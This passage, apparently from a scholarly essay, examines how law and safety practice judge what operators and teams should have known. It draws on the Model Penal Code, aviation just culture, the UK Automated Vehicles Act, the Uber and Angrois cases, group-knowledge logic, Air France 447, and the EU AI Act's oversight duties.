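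The argument is harder to extend to operators who set no limits. Ana had a duty to guard against overheating, and Kiener infers from such a duty that the person had a chance to take precautions. But an employer can give someone a duty without the means to fulfil it, as Gaube and colleagues warned. If Ana could not change the display or the computer's settings, the engineer who specified them fits Kiener's description better than she does.

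Strict answerability also leaves the question of knowledge open. One excuse Baum and colleagues accept is ignorance that the person could not reasonably have been expected to dispel. To decide whether the group leader has that excuse, someone still has to determine what awareness she could have attained.

Much of that depends on how closely she should have inspected the agent's work. Baum and colleagues require inspection in proportion to the risk but don't specify an amount. Suppose the agent handles 1,600 messages in a week, eight of which are refusals to students, and she reads a random 5 percent. She will read 80 messages but on average only 0.4 of the refusals, so she will probably see none. A count of refusals by type of sender would show the pattern immediately. Whether she should have asked for that count is the same kind of question as whether an operator should have opened a second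 screen.

Her written instructions could at least provide better evidence than investigators usually have. They record some of what she anticipated before anyone knew the outcome, so hindsight cannot distort them. If they include a warning that students must not be left unsupervised, she can hardly claim that the danger never occurred to her. If they do not mention students, she may have overlooked the danger or thought it too obvious to write down.

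## How law and safety rules judge what an operator should have known

A criminal court has to settle what the defendant must have known before it can convict. Many American states have based their answer on the *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962. According to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*, the section on guilty states of mind is written mainly for legislatures and recommends replacing vague terms such as "maliciously" with four defined ones. No other part of the Code has influenced American criminal law more, according to *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022).

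### From purpose to strict liability

Suppose the reactor's cooling pump is failing, the operator leaves the standby pump off, and a burst pipe scalds a technician. The table gives the Code's four grades and adds strict liability, which requires no guilty state of mind.

| Grade | What the person must know about the harm | Example | Awareness that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing it is the person's conscious aim | The operator wants to injure the technician | Actual |
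| Knowledge | It is practically certain | The operator wants to save the batch and is sure that the pipe will burst | Actual |
| Recklessness | There is a substantial and unjustifiable risk, which the person consciously disregards | The operator suspects the pump but carries on | Actual |
| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk | The operator misses a reading in plain view | Attainable |
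| Strict liability | Nothing | A law against releasing hot water into a river makes no exception for ignorance | Neither |

The Code allows strict liability, which it calls absolute liability, for minor offences and where another statute plainly imposes it. If a law does not specify a state of mind, prosecutors must prove at least recklessness, which requires that the operator was aware of the risk. This is less demanding than Zimmerman's and Levy's condition for blame, because a reckless operator need not believe that taking the risk is wrong.

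Negligence under the Code also requires that the failure to perceive the risk be a "gross deviation" from the care a reasonable person would take, so ordinary carelessness is not enough. Carla, who missed a plain reading on a quiet shift, might have fallen short of that care, but one lapse in a careful record would probably not be a gross deviation. The Code also judges the failure in light of the circumstances the person knew. An operator who saw the valve at 90 percent on a cool day and did not recognize the risk is therefore easier to convict than one who never saw the reading, unless the second operator's job included checking it.

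Where an offence requires knowledge of an existing fact, the Code accepts awareness of a high probability, unless the person actually believes the fact is false. An operator who understood that two high gauges made a stuck valve 87 percent likely would probably count as knowing that it was stuck. Broersen's definition of "knowingly doing" requires certainty. If the offence requires knowledge of a result, such as damage to the plant, the Code requires the operator to be aware that the result is practically certain. An 87 percent probability probably falls short of that, in which case ignoring both gauges would be reckless.

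Prosecutors usually accuse operators of failing to act. Under the Code, a failure to act can be a crime only if the law imposes a duty to act and the person was physically able to do so. Role responsibility and the control condition therefore come before the question of what the operator knew.

### The reasonable operator

To judge negligence, a court compares the defendant with a reasonable person "in the actor's situation". Under the Code's official commentary, that situation includes blindness or a sudden heart attack, but not intelligence or temperament. For an operator, it would plausibly include the displays, workload and duties. It is less clear how far it includes poor training.

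English civil law makes no allowance for a driver's inexperience. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the Court of Appeal held a learner to the standard of a competent driver. The rule protects the injured person, who suffers the same harm whether or not the driver is a beginner. But it suits compensation better than punishment, since a beginner may be unable to meet the standard.

In a control room, it is fairer to compare an operator with a competent person who has the same role and the training the employer provided. This sets a higher standard for an experienced shift supervisor than for a new operator.

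### Just culture in aviation

Aviation regulators have a practical reason to punish fewer mistakes. Smaller incidents often precede accidents, but regulators can learn from them only if the people involved report them, and fear of prosecution may stop them from doing so. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) therefore combines a duty to report significant safety risks, normally within 72 hours, with a policy called just culture. Under it, organisations do not punish front-line staff for actions, omissions or decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but they do not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

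Employers may not penalize staff on the basis of a report, and authorities may not use its contents against them in disciplinary or administrative proceedings. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct. Nor does it cover a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" combined with a profound failure to take the care that was evidently required, causing foreseeable damage or seriously compromising safety.

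This wording leaves unclear whether it requires actual or only attainable awareness. "Disregard" suggests that the person noticed the risk, while "obvious" suggests it is enough that any competent person would have noticed it. An air traffic controller who looks at two converging aircraft without registering the danger could be judged either way. The Model Penal Code avoids the problem by requiring that a reckless person disregard the risk "consciously".

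The protection also leaves national criminal law in place, so a prosecutor who learns of an event from a crash rather than a report can still bring charges. The regulation's preamble asks countries to spare officials who analyse the reports from prosecution for decisions that were appropriate given the information available at the time and look wrong only in hindsight. This request does not cover the pilots and controllers who make the reports.

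Sidney Dekker has objected that a just culture still needs somebody to separate honest mistakes from gross negligence, and that who draws this line matters more than where it is. A manager, a prosecutor and a fellow pilot may judge the same lapse differently. In a student thesis at Lund University, *A system safety perspective of 'Gross Negligence'* (2023), Langejan concluded that a single European understanding of the line is unrealistic, but also argued that Europe cannot have a common just culture policy without one.

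Supporters reply that organisations can agree in advance on how to decide. The European Transport Workers' Federation's *Just culture declaration* (2018) calls for internal rules that set out how to identify unacceptable behaviour and who takes part in the process. The regulation already requires employers to consult staff representatives when they write their just culture rules, and it requires each country to designate a body to hear complaints. Agreeing on a process in advance is a reasonable answer to Dekker's question about who decides within a company, but it does little for consistency between countries and does not bind a criminal court.

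### A warning that the driver can perceive

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* ties a driver's criminal liability to a signal from the car. The government may authorize a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone watching it so they can intervene immediately. The person in a position to take control is the "user-in-charge". *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), Part 2 of the Act, gives this person immunity from offences arising from the way the car drives itself. The immunity does not cover the person's own condition or qualifications, so it would not excuse being drunk.

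The immunity ends once the car has issued a "transition demand", which tells the user-in-charge to take control within a certain period, and that period has run out. As far as is reasonably practicable, the government must ensure that:

- anyone who might legally be the user-in-charge, including people with disabilities, can perceive the demand;
- the period is long enough to prepare and take over, and the car keeps driving safely in the meantime;
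- the car gives another alert when the period ends, and copes safely if the person has not responded.

This tests whether the person could have been aware, and it applies mostly to the car's design. Someone who slept through a proper demand would lose the immunity even though they never knew about the demand. Prosecutors would still have to prove an offence, such as careless driving. The immunity would continue if the harm resulted from the car's failure to cope safely when the person did not respond.

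The Act sets no minimum number of seconds. Saghafian and colleagues reported that people often need about 27 seconds to recover from another task. If so, a ten-second period would be hard to justify for a user-in-charge who may legally be absorbed in something else.

Before a demand, the user-in-charge keeps the immunity even if they are aware of a danger. Someone who saw the car drifting toward a cyclist and did nothing would apparently commit no driving offence. That result is uncomfortable, but a duty to act on whatever they noticed could penalize people for watching the road, and a duty to watch would bring back the monitoring that the car is supposed to make unnecessary.

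A defendant who claims the immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that no transition period had expired, which would usually require the car's records. Other offences in the Act depend on what the person should have known. Using a self-driving car in a dangerous state is an offence if the danger would have been obvious to "a competent and careful user" when the self-driving feature was switched on. Someone accused of using a vehicle with neither a driver nor licensed oversight has a defence if they prove that they did not know this and could not reasonably have been expected to know.

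None of this protects drivers yet. The Act became law in May 2024, but its user-in-charge provisions were still not in force in late 2026. The government cannot authorize any vehicle until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles, and ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) shows that the statement was still a draft in September. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), most of the permit rules for automated passenger services came into force on 15 May 2026, and restrictions on marketing cars as "self-driving" follow on 7 January 2027. The Department for Transport expects the full Act to take effect from the second half of 2027.

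### Two prosecutions

In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to monitor the car. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Vasquez was looking down for most of that time and looked up about a second before the crash. The Board concluded that her phone had distracted her, while her lawyers said she had been checking work messages.

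Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which in Arizona requires a gross failure to perceive a substantial and unjustifiable risk, much as in the Model Penal Code. There was a strong case that she could have been aware of the danger, because the police concluded that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash, and watching the road was her job. The Board also criticized Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation can cause. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 not to charge the company.

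Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, so no jury weighed these arguments. A plea bargain can settle a case without establishing what the operator could have noticed. The judge accepted the plea and imposed three years of supervised probation. In Arizona, endangerment is a less serious offence than the original charge, but it requires recklessness. Vasquez therefore admitted a more culpable state of mind than the original charge required, in return for a lighter sentence.

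The other case went to trial. In July 2013, a train derailed on a curve at Angrois, outside Santiago de Compostela in Spain. RTVE's *La jueza informa a favor del indulto "parcial" al maquinista de Alvia* (2026) reports 80 dead and more than 140 injured. The driver, Francisco Garzón, had taken a work call of about 100 seconds from the conductor. At 200 km/h, a train covers more than five kilometres in that time. He lost track of where he was and entered the curve at about 179 km/h, although the limit was 80. The automatic protection on that stretch did not enforce the limit.

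Garzón was driving the train himself, but his case raised the same problem as that of a supervisor who misses a reading. He knew the route and had the information to work out where to brake. In 2024, a court in Santiago convicted him of gross professional negligence because he had stopped paying proper attention and braked too late. It also convicted Andrés Cortabitarte, the former safety head of the railway infrastructure company Adif, for failing to ensure that the company controlled the danger at the curve. The court treated the driver's lapse and the missing protection as separate faults, so neither excused the other.

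Cortabitarte was later acquitted, leaving Garzón the only person convicted, according to El Español's *La jueza suspende la entrada a prisión del maquinista de Angrois* (2026). In September 2026, a judge supported a partial pardon for Garzón on grounds of "justice and equity", El Español's *La jueza de Santiago, a favor de indultar al maquinista de Angrois* (2026) reported. The judge wrote that he would bear the moral condemnation for life, whether or not he went to prison.

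Garzón's sentence of two and a half years still stands, but in October the judge suspended his entry to prison while the pardon is considered (elDiario.es, *La jueza suspende la entrada a prisión del maquinista del Alvia*, 2026). A victims' organization complained that after 13 years nobody was responsible (Pérez Vilar, *El maquinista de Angrois recibe «con tranquilidad» la suspensión de su entrada*, 2026). A pardon can reduce the punishment of an operator who should have known better, but it does not hold anyone else responsible for the missing protection.

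### Measuring what a firm should have known

Companies can also be at fault for what they failed to find out. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes a way to measure what a firm that relies on AI systems knew or could have known. Each method the firm has for checking a fact gets a score:

score = (1 − error rate) / (1 + search time / reference time)

The reference time depends on the context. The firm's knowledge of the fact is the highest score that any of its available methods achieves.

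Suppose a chemical company could use an AI system to search its maintenance records for signs that a pump is failing. The search takes 6 minutes, and the reference time is an hour. Retrieving the records, summarizing them and verifying the summary each have a 5 percent error rate. If these errors are independent, the total error rate is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent, and the score is 0.78. A manual search that takes 9 hours and has a 2 percent error rate scores 0.10.

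Perrier uses these scores to define legal states of mind:

- A firm has actual knowledge if it ran a check whose score, calculated cautiously, meets a high threshold.
- It has constructive knowledge, meaning that the law treats it as knowing, if it could have run a good enough check but did not.
- It is wilfully blind if it deliberately avoids a quick, reliable check of something it already thinks highly probable.
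- It is reckless if it relies on a method despite clear evidence that the method is unreliable.
- It is negligent if its systems leave it unable to find out enough of the facts that matter legally.

If the threshold for constructive knowledge were 0.7, the chemical company should have known about the pump. But with a reference time of 6 minutes, which might suit an emergency better, the score would fall to 0.43 and the company would be excused. As with Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame, the formula makes the consequences of such choices precise, but people still have to make the choices. Perrier tested the approach only in a toy simulation of two invented firms with 62 documents, so it can't yet guide courts in setting the thresholds.

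The measure could also discourage firms from improving their systems, because a better search tool increases what they should have known. Perrier partly addresses this by also faulting firms that fail to invest in adequate systems. In one example, a bank saves money by keeping an outdated fraud detector while its competitors adopt better ones. A regulator could then argue that the bank had constructive knowledge of the money laundering it failed to detect. But a high score for the company is weak evidence of what the operator on duty should have known, since the operator may not have had access to the maintenance records or the six minutes needed to search them.

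## What a supervisory team knew

A control room or cockpit usually has more than one person in it, and they rarely all see the same things. Investigators may find that nobody on a team knew what was wrong, although the team would have known if its members had told each other what they saw. Whether anyone is to blame then depends partly on what it means for a group to know something.

### Four kinds of knowledge

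Suppose cooling water reaches a reactor through two pipes, east and west, and an alarm signals that one of them has burst. Closing the valve on the burst pipe prevents any damage. Closing the other valve, or both, leaves the reactor without enough cooling, and leaving both open floods the pumps. Operator A can see how much water enters the east pipe, and Operator B, at another desk, can see how much leaves it. The inflow may be 30 or 40 litres a second, and a burst pipe loses 10.

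| Flow in (A sees this) | Flow out (B sees this) | Burst pipe |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | West |
| 40 | 30 | East |
| 30 | 30 | West |
| 30 | 20 | East |

In fact A's instrument reads 40 and B's reads 30, so the east pipe has burst. A cannot tell the second row from the first, and B cannot tell the second from the third.

A's knowledge of the inflow is individual knowledge. Mutual knowledge is what everyone in the group knows, such as the fact that one of the pipes has burst. Distributed knowledge is what the members would know if they pooled their information, including, in this case, which pipe burst. Formally, a group cannot tell two states apart if none of its members can, and it has distributed knowledge of a fact if the fact is true in every state the group cannot tell apart from the real one.

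Common knowledge, the most demanding kind, requires that everyone knows the fact, knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If the alarm is a siren in a room that A and B share, the burst is common knowledge between them. If it is a silent light on each desk, the burst may be only mutual knowledge, because A cannot be sure that B's light is working.

### The coordinated-attack problem

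A message can give one person knowledge that was previously only distributed. But messages that may get lost cannot create common knowledge, as the coordinated-attack problem shows. Two generals are camped on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will lose. They can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture.

The first general sends a message proposing an attack at dawn. It arrives, but the first general doesn't know that and so won't risk attacking. The second general sends a confirmation but doesn't know whether it arrived. If the first general acknowledges the confirmation, the first general can't be sure the acknowledgement arrived either. Each message delivered adds one more level of knowledge about what the other general knows, and common knowledge requires infinitely many such levels.

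No number of messages is enough for the generals to attack safely. Suppose they had a safe rule for attacking after some number of deliveries, and consider the smallest number that would do. If the last message had been lost, its sender would not have noticed and would still have attacked. For the rule to be safe, the other general would have had to attack too, so one delivery fewer would have been enough. This contradicts the assumption that the number was the smallest. Generals who will not attack without any messages can therefore never attack safely. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses showed in a 1990 analysis of the problem that guaranteed simultaneous action requires common knowledge.

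Most teamwork needs much less. If B called out "30", A would know to close the east valve. A could do this alone, so it would not matter whether B knew that A had heard.

Common knowledge matters when one person acting alone would be so dangerous that the team cannot accept any risk of it. Suppose A and B had to close two valves at the same moment from opposite ends of the site, and closing only one would burst another pipe. If their radio lost one message in 100, A could send "close at 3:15" three times. If the losses were independent, B would miss all three one time in a million. They would still not have common knowledge, but going ahead would usually be reasonable. People who speak face to face come closer to common knowledge, because each can see that the other has heard.

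### Blaming the pair

In *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, Naumov and Tao also apply their definition of blame to groups. A group is blamable if the outcome occurred and the members had a joint plan that would have prevented it in every state the group could not distinguish from the real one.

Suppose A and B do nothing and the pumps flood. Each operator thought two states were possible and had no action that was safe in both, so neither is individually blamable. Together, their readings rule out every state but the real one. In that state, the pair could have prevented the flooding if A had closed the east valve and B had left the west valve alone, so the pair is blamable.

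This verdict does not depend on whether A and B spoke or could have spoken. In the model, everyone acts at once in a single round, with no earlier chance to ask a question, and only the analyst pools the information.

The group also doesn't have to be the smallest one that could have prevented the outcome. If A and B are blamable, so is the group of A, B and the cleaner. Naumov and Tao defend this as ordinary usage, citing a headline about people blaming millennials for the decline of American cheese, which readers don't take to mean that no millennial likes the cheese. So blaming a group in this sense does not show that any particular member did something wrong.

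### Whether the team could have pooled its knowledge

One could require more than distributed knowledge before blaming a team. The table compares three standards for a case in which the operators had time to talk but never did.

| What the team must have had | Same room | Separate rooms with a telephone | No means of contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed knowledge of what to do | Blamable | Blamable | Blamable |
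| A feasible way to pool what they knew | Blamable if either had a reason to speak | Blamable if either had a reason to call | Not blamable |
| Common knowledge of the plan | Not blamable | Not blamable | Not blamable |

The first standard is unfair to operators who had no means of contact. The third lets a team escape blame by staying silent, because a plan nobody has mentioned is seldom common knowledge. This third standard is reasonable only where acting without common knowledge would have been dangerous, as it was for the generals.

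The second standard, the team's version of attainable awareness, is the fairest. To apply it, an investigator must establish that the operators had a working communication channel, enough time, and some reason to think a colleague had useful information. If a call takes 20 seconds and the pumps take five minutes to flood, lack of time is a poor excuse. But if A had never learned that B's instrument existed, A had no reason to call.

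If the team could have pooled its information, individual members may also be to blame for not asking for it or sharing it. Suppose A knew that B had the other reading, and that B would always answer the telephone truthfully and leave the valves alone. Then A knew how to prevent the damage by calling B and acting on the answer. Under Naumov and Tao's later definition, which covers several steps, A would be responsible.

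### The duty to warn

Naumov and Tao (2019), in *Duty to Warn in Strategic Games*, define a second kind of blame for cases where a person knows the remedy but cannot apply it. A person is to blame in this sense if the harm occurred and they knew how someone else could have prevented it. To know this, they must have been able to identify one action for the other person that would have prevented the harm in every state they could not distinguish from the real one.

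Naumov and Tao use the example of Tatiana Tarasoff, who was killed in 1969. A student at the University of California, Berkeley, had told a psychiatrist at the university's clinic that he intended to buy a gun and murder her. The psychiatrist reported this to the campus police. In Naumov and Tao's simplified model, the danger comes in either October or November, and her parents can save her by taking her on holiday that month. The parents are not blamable because they do not know which month it is, but the university knows and is blamable for not warning them.

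The California Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that a therapist in this position must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which may mean giving a warning.

The same idea covers a supervisor who sees a colleague's error. Suppose a shift supervisor has both flow readings but no valve controls, sees A about to close the west valve, and says nothing. The ordinary definition does not make the supervisor blamable, because the supervisor cannot prevent the damage alone. The duty to warn does, because the supervisor knew that A should close the east valve instead. This fits the common view that it is wrong to watch a colleague make a dangerous mistake and say nothing.

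But the definition does not require that the supervisor could have given a warning. A supervisor whose telephone was dead would be just as blamable, and so would one who had no idea that A was about to make a mistake. The court's requirement of reasonable care avoids these results. The court's duty is wider in another way, because it covers danger that a therapist should have recognized by the standards of the profession. It therefore takes into account what a party could have known, while Naumov and Tao count only what follows from the information the party had.

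The definition also misses a simple and useful kind of message. B knew that the outflow was 30 but not which valve A should close, so under the definition B had no duty to warn A. Yet telling A the outflow would have been enough to prevent the damage.

### Responsibility gaps and diffusion

When several people make decisions in turn, the order can affect who is responsible. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, hold a person responsible for a bad outcome if that person had an action that would have prevented it whatever the others did. A set of rules has a responsibility gap if the bad outcome can occur with nobody responsible, and diffusion of responsibility if more than one person can be responsible for the same outcome.

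In one of their examples, two factories stand beside a river, and the fish die only if both factories pollute it. If both do, each is responsible, because either could have saved the fish by not polluting. In another, a prisoner escapes execution only if a clemency board and the state governor both support clemency. If both refuse, neither is responsible, because neither could have saved the prisoner alone.

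Emergency controls can have the same defects. If either of two operators can stop a machine and neither does, responsibility is diffuse. If stopping it requires both operators and neither acts, there is a gap in responsibility.

Changing the order in which people choose sometimes removes a responsibility gap. Suppose a dance competition requires each team to present a man and a woman in costumes of the same colour. Ann, Bob and Charles each choose red, white or blue. If they choose at the same time, none of them can guarantee a match, so there is a responsibility gap. If Ann chooses first, Bob and Charles can each match her, and both are responsible if neither does. If Ann chooses last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible if the team is disqualified.

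Having the board and the governor decide on clemency one after the other does not remove the gap. If the board goes first and refuses, the governor can no longer save the prisoner, but the board could not have guaranteed clemency by supporting it. No order can remove diffusion that exists when people act at the same time either, because each person still has an action that would have prevented the outcome.

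Jiang and Naumov also proved how hard it is to check for these defects when the rules are written as a logical formula and the order is fixed. Checking that there is no diffusion is Π₂-complete, which roughly means it is as hard as any question of the form "for every x, is there a y such that a given condition holds?" Checking that there is no gap is Π₃-complete, which extends the form to "for every x, is there a y such that, for every z, the condition holds?" Surprisingly, checking that there is neither a gap nor diffusion is only Π₂-complete.

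Computer scientists do not expect to find an efficient general method for any of these problems, but this is no obstacle in a small control room. Five people with two options each have only 32 combinations of choices, which a designer can list in a table, while 20 people have more than a million.

The theory assumes that each person knows every earlier choice. Making one operator act last can close a responsibility gap, but it is unfair to that operator if they can't see what the others chose.

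### Shared and distributed situation awareness

Human-factors researchers disagree about what a team's awareness consists of. Endsley and colleagues treat awareness as something individuals have. In their view, a team's awareness is good if each member has the awareness their own job requires, and shared awareness is the overlap in members' awareness of the matters their jobs have in common. Researchers can measure this overlap by freezing a simulation, questioning each member separately and comparing the answers.

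Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and Guy Walker instead treat awareness as a property of people and machines together. In *Pilot error versus sociotechnical systems failure?*, Salmon, Walker and Stanton write that the right information must reach the right person or device at the right time, but nobody has to know everything. Two pilots may rightly interpret the same airspeed differently because they have different tasks. They call an exchange of awareness a "transaction", which in their theory can take place between two machines. To study a system, they draw a network of concepts such as "airspeed" and "altitude", with links showing how they are related.

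In the burst-pipe example, questioning A and B separately would show that neither knew which pipe had burst. A network of the kind Salmon and colleagues draw could show that the information at the two desks, taken together, identified the pipe. But it would not show whether A could have understood B's reading. Also, a flow meter that reads 40 is not aware of anything in the sense that matters for blame.

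Distributed situation awareness is easy to confuse with distributed knowledge, which includes information that nobody has exchanged. A and B therefore had distributed knowledge that the east pipe had burst. But Salmon and colleagues would say that the control room had lost awareness, because the information did not reach the people who needed it.

### Air France Flight 447

Both ideas apply to the loss of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 that left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. The main source is *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French air accident investigation authority, whose reports are not meant to assign blame. The crew were a captain and two co-pilots. The junior co-pilot, who was flying, had 2,936 hours of experience, and the senior one had 6,547.

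Before the emergency, the junior co-pilot was uneasy about crossing a band of storms near the equator and wanted to climb. The captain knew this but gave no decision. At about 2:02 universal time, he left the cockpit to rest without giving instructions for the crossing. Before waking the senior co-pilot, he had implied that the junior one would stand in for him, but he never settled their roles with both men present. The co-pilots expected turbulence. Neither mentioned that ice crystals could block the tubes that measure airspeed, although pilots had access to information about earlier incidents.

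At 2:10:05, after ice had probably blocked the pitot tubes, the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft's computers had detected that the speed measurements were inconsistent, but they displayed only the consequences, not the cause. The junior co-pilot said, "I have the controls", and raised the nose sharply after his colleague acknowledged this.

Within about ten seconds, both men knew something was wrong with the speed readings. The senior co-pilot also read out that the flight controls had changed to a mode with less protection. In that mode the aircraft could stall, meaning its wings could meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. BEA thought the junior co-pilot might not have fully taken this in.

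The senior co-pilot saw that they were climbing and asked his colleague several times to descend. The junior co-pilot agreed and lowered the nose somewhat, but not enough to stop the climb. He never said what he was trying to do, and the senior co-pilot probably did not know how strongly his colleague had been pulling back. Each pilot had his own side-stick, and BEA noted that one pilot cannot easily see how the other is moving his. Flying at night in cloud also made it harder to judge the aircraft's attitude.

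From 2:10:51, the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The remedy was to lower the nose, but the junior co-pilot applied full thrust and kept raising the nose. Neither man mentioned the warning. BEA could not rule out that they had failed to identify it, because another alarm had sounded for 34 of the previous 46 seconds.

They may also have heard the warning and doubted it. It had sounded briefly just after the autopilot disconnected, and guidance symbols on the main display now indicated that the pilot should raise the nose. The junior co-pilot may have thought they were flying too fast. In earlier incidents, almost all the crews who heard a stall warning considered it irrelevant.

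At 2:11:37, the senior co-pilot said "controls to the left" and took over. The junior co-pilot took control back almost immediately without saying so. Who was flying had been close to common knowledge since their exchange at the start, but after this it no longer was.

The captain returned to the cockpit at about 2:11:42. The stall warning was sounding as he approached, and he must have noticed the nose-up attitude and the vibration. But he had missed the previous minute and a half. The co-pilots told him that they had lost control and had tried everything, without explaining what they had done.

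Moments later, the warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled and falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. The warning relied on readings that the computers rejected whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots. When the junior co-pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning resumed. At least twice, he responded by pulling back, which silenced it.

According to Salmon and colleagues, at 2:13:40 the junior co-pilot told the captain that he had "had the stick back the whole time". Seconds later, both co-pilots were moving their side-sticks at once, and the junior one handed over control. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28. BEA thought it was probably too late to recover when the captain returned. The captain may therefore have failed the control condition for responsibility, as well as the epistemic one, in those last minutes.

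Salmon and colleagues used BEA's report and a translation of the cockpit voice recording to build a network of the information in use during each phase. They also listed the concepts that were missing and identified four ways exchanges failed.

| Kind of failure | Example | Who or what was involved |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Nothing told the pilots that the airspeed tubes had frozen | Tubes, displays and co-pilots |
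| Inappropriate | The frozen tubes supplied wrong speeds | Tubes and cockpit systems |
| Incomplete | The co-pilots did not give the captain a full account of events | All three pilots |
| Misunderstood | The pilots did not act on the stall warning as intended | Warning system and pilots |

Two analysts refined the networks together, and a third coded the report independently. The third agreed with the other two on 91 percent of the concepts in the networks, but only 75 percent of the missing ones. The researchers did not measure agreement on the links between concepts.

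The lower figure matters more for blame, because the missing concepts are what somebody supposedly should have known. Agreement on these concepts is also limited evidence. The analysts took them from BEA's statements about what the crew or the systems lacked, so even perfect agreement would show only that the analysts had read the report in the same way. Nobody involved in the flight or the investigation checked the results. Calling the stall warning "misunderstood" also assumes that the pilots heard it, which BEA left open.

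The two co-pilots may well have had distributed knowledge of what to do. One could feel that he was pulling back, the other had read out that the protection had gone, and the warning was sounding. A perfect reasoner with all this information would probably have lowered the nose, so the pair would be blamable under Naumov and Tao's definition.

The two co-pilots were sitting side by side and could have shared what they knew in one sentence. But each had only seconds to realize what the other did not know, amid alarms and confusing messages. Neither had practised manual flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude, and no regulation required training for two co-pilots working without a captain. It was reasonable to expect the junior co-pilot to say what he was doing, but these conditions greatly reduce any blame for his silence.

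### Who answers when "the system" loses awareness

Salmon and colleagues conclude that the system of crew, cockpit and aircraft lost awareness, rather than the crew alone. *Broken components versus broken systems*, an earlier reply by Salmon, Walker and Stanton to Dekker's critique of situation awareness, made the general case. It discusses a 2007 collision between a truck and a passenger train at a level crossing near Kerang, Australia, which killed 11 people on the train. The truck driver had used the crossing once a week for seven years without meeting a train, and did not notice that the warning lights were flashing. Prosecutors accused him of failing to keep a proper lookout, but a jury acquitted him.

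Salmon and colleagues argue that the loss of awareness was the system's fault, not the driver's. Information about earlier near misses had not reached everyone who needed it, a risk assessment had raised too little concern, and physical features hid the approaching train. These facts are good reasons to look beyond the driver, but they do not by themselves excuse him, since several people can be at fault for the same accident, as the trial court held in the Angrois case.

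Their general explanation is also circular. They say the system lost awareness because awareness is an emergent property of such systems, and that we know it is emergent because it cannot be reduced to what individuals think. The same would be true of a crossing where nothing had gone wrong. The particular exchanges that failed explain the accident much better.

In their version of Dekker's imagined trial, the doctor replies that the record of the patient's drug reaction was somewhere in the system but never reached him. Counsel then calls the next fourteen witnesses, including the designer, the trainer, the chief executive and the nurses, together as "the system". That might be a good way to learn from the death, but it is a poor way to decide who was responsible. The fourteen had different information and powers, so a court would need to question them separately to find out who could have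 got the record to the doctor. Treating them as one witness could create a responsibility gap where none existed.

For each failed exchange of information on Flight 447, an investigator can ask who could have prevented the failure and what they knew. The captain could have left instructions, and the junior co-pilot could have described his inputs. Redesigning the side-sticks or adding a message about the frozen tubes was up to the manufacturer and the regulators, who had much longer to think than the crew did.

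Airbus, Air France and the safety authorities had some of the necessary information. BEA found that they had exchanged a great deal about ice in airspeed tubes. The European regulator had decided not to require airlines to replace the tubes, and Air France modified its first aircraft on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash. The organisations all relied on crews to apply the procedure for unreliable airspeed. Pilots in earlier incidents had repeatedly failed to apply it, but the organisations had not recognized this as a risk. To decide whether they should have, an investigator would have to examine what the incident reports contained and who was responsible for comparing them.

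## Duties to make a system's limitations knowable

If operators must answer for what they could have known, somebody has to make it possible for them to know it. Ana could not have discovered that her pump was failing, because the people who chose her control room's display picked one without a valve reading. Similarly, an operator can't allow for a system's poor performance in cold weather unless the manufacturer has discovered the problem and explained it in a form the operator can use on the job.

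The EU's AI Act imposes duties of this kind. Aviation regulators had already set similar duties for cockpits, but their rules did not prevent two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX.

### Who owes what under the AI Act

Most of the Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, these include safety components of critical infrastructure, exam-scoring software and tools that sort job applications. The "provider" is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and the "deployer" is the organization that uses it. The Act's term "operator" covers both organizations, but not the person at the controls.

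Three articles assign the main duties. Their texts are in the European Commission's *Article 13*, *Article 14* and *Article 26*.

| Article | Who must act | For whose use | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Deployer | Supply instructions that state the system's tested accuracy, its limitations, foreseeable risks and the oversight measures |
| 14 | Provider | The people who oversee the system | Design it so that they can understand its capacities and limitations, detect anomalies, interpret and override its output, and stop it safely |
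| 26 | Deployer | The people who oversee the system | Choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them |
| 26 | Deployer | Provider and authorities | Monitor the system, report risks and suspend its use if it may be dangerous |

Suppose a company sells an AI system that checks a city's gas network for leaks. It detects 98 percent of leaks in ordinary weather but only 80 percent below −10 degrees. Article 13 requires the provider to state the expected accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that affect it, so the instructions must say that the system detects fewer leaks in severe cold. If 1 check in 1,000 involves a leak and the false-alarm rate is 1 percent, the chance of a leak when the system raises no alarm is about 1 in 50,000 in ordinary weather and about 1 in 5,000 in severe cold. An operator who doesn't know about the limitation will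 be too confident in severe cold that no alarm means no leak.

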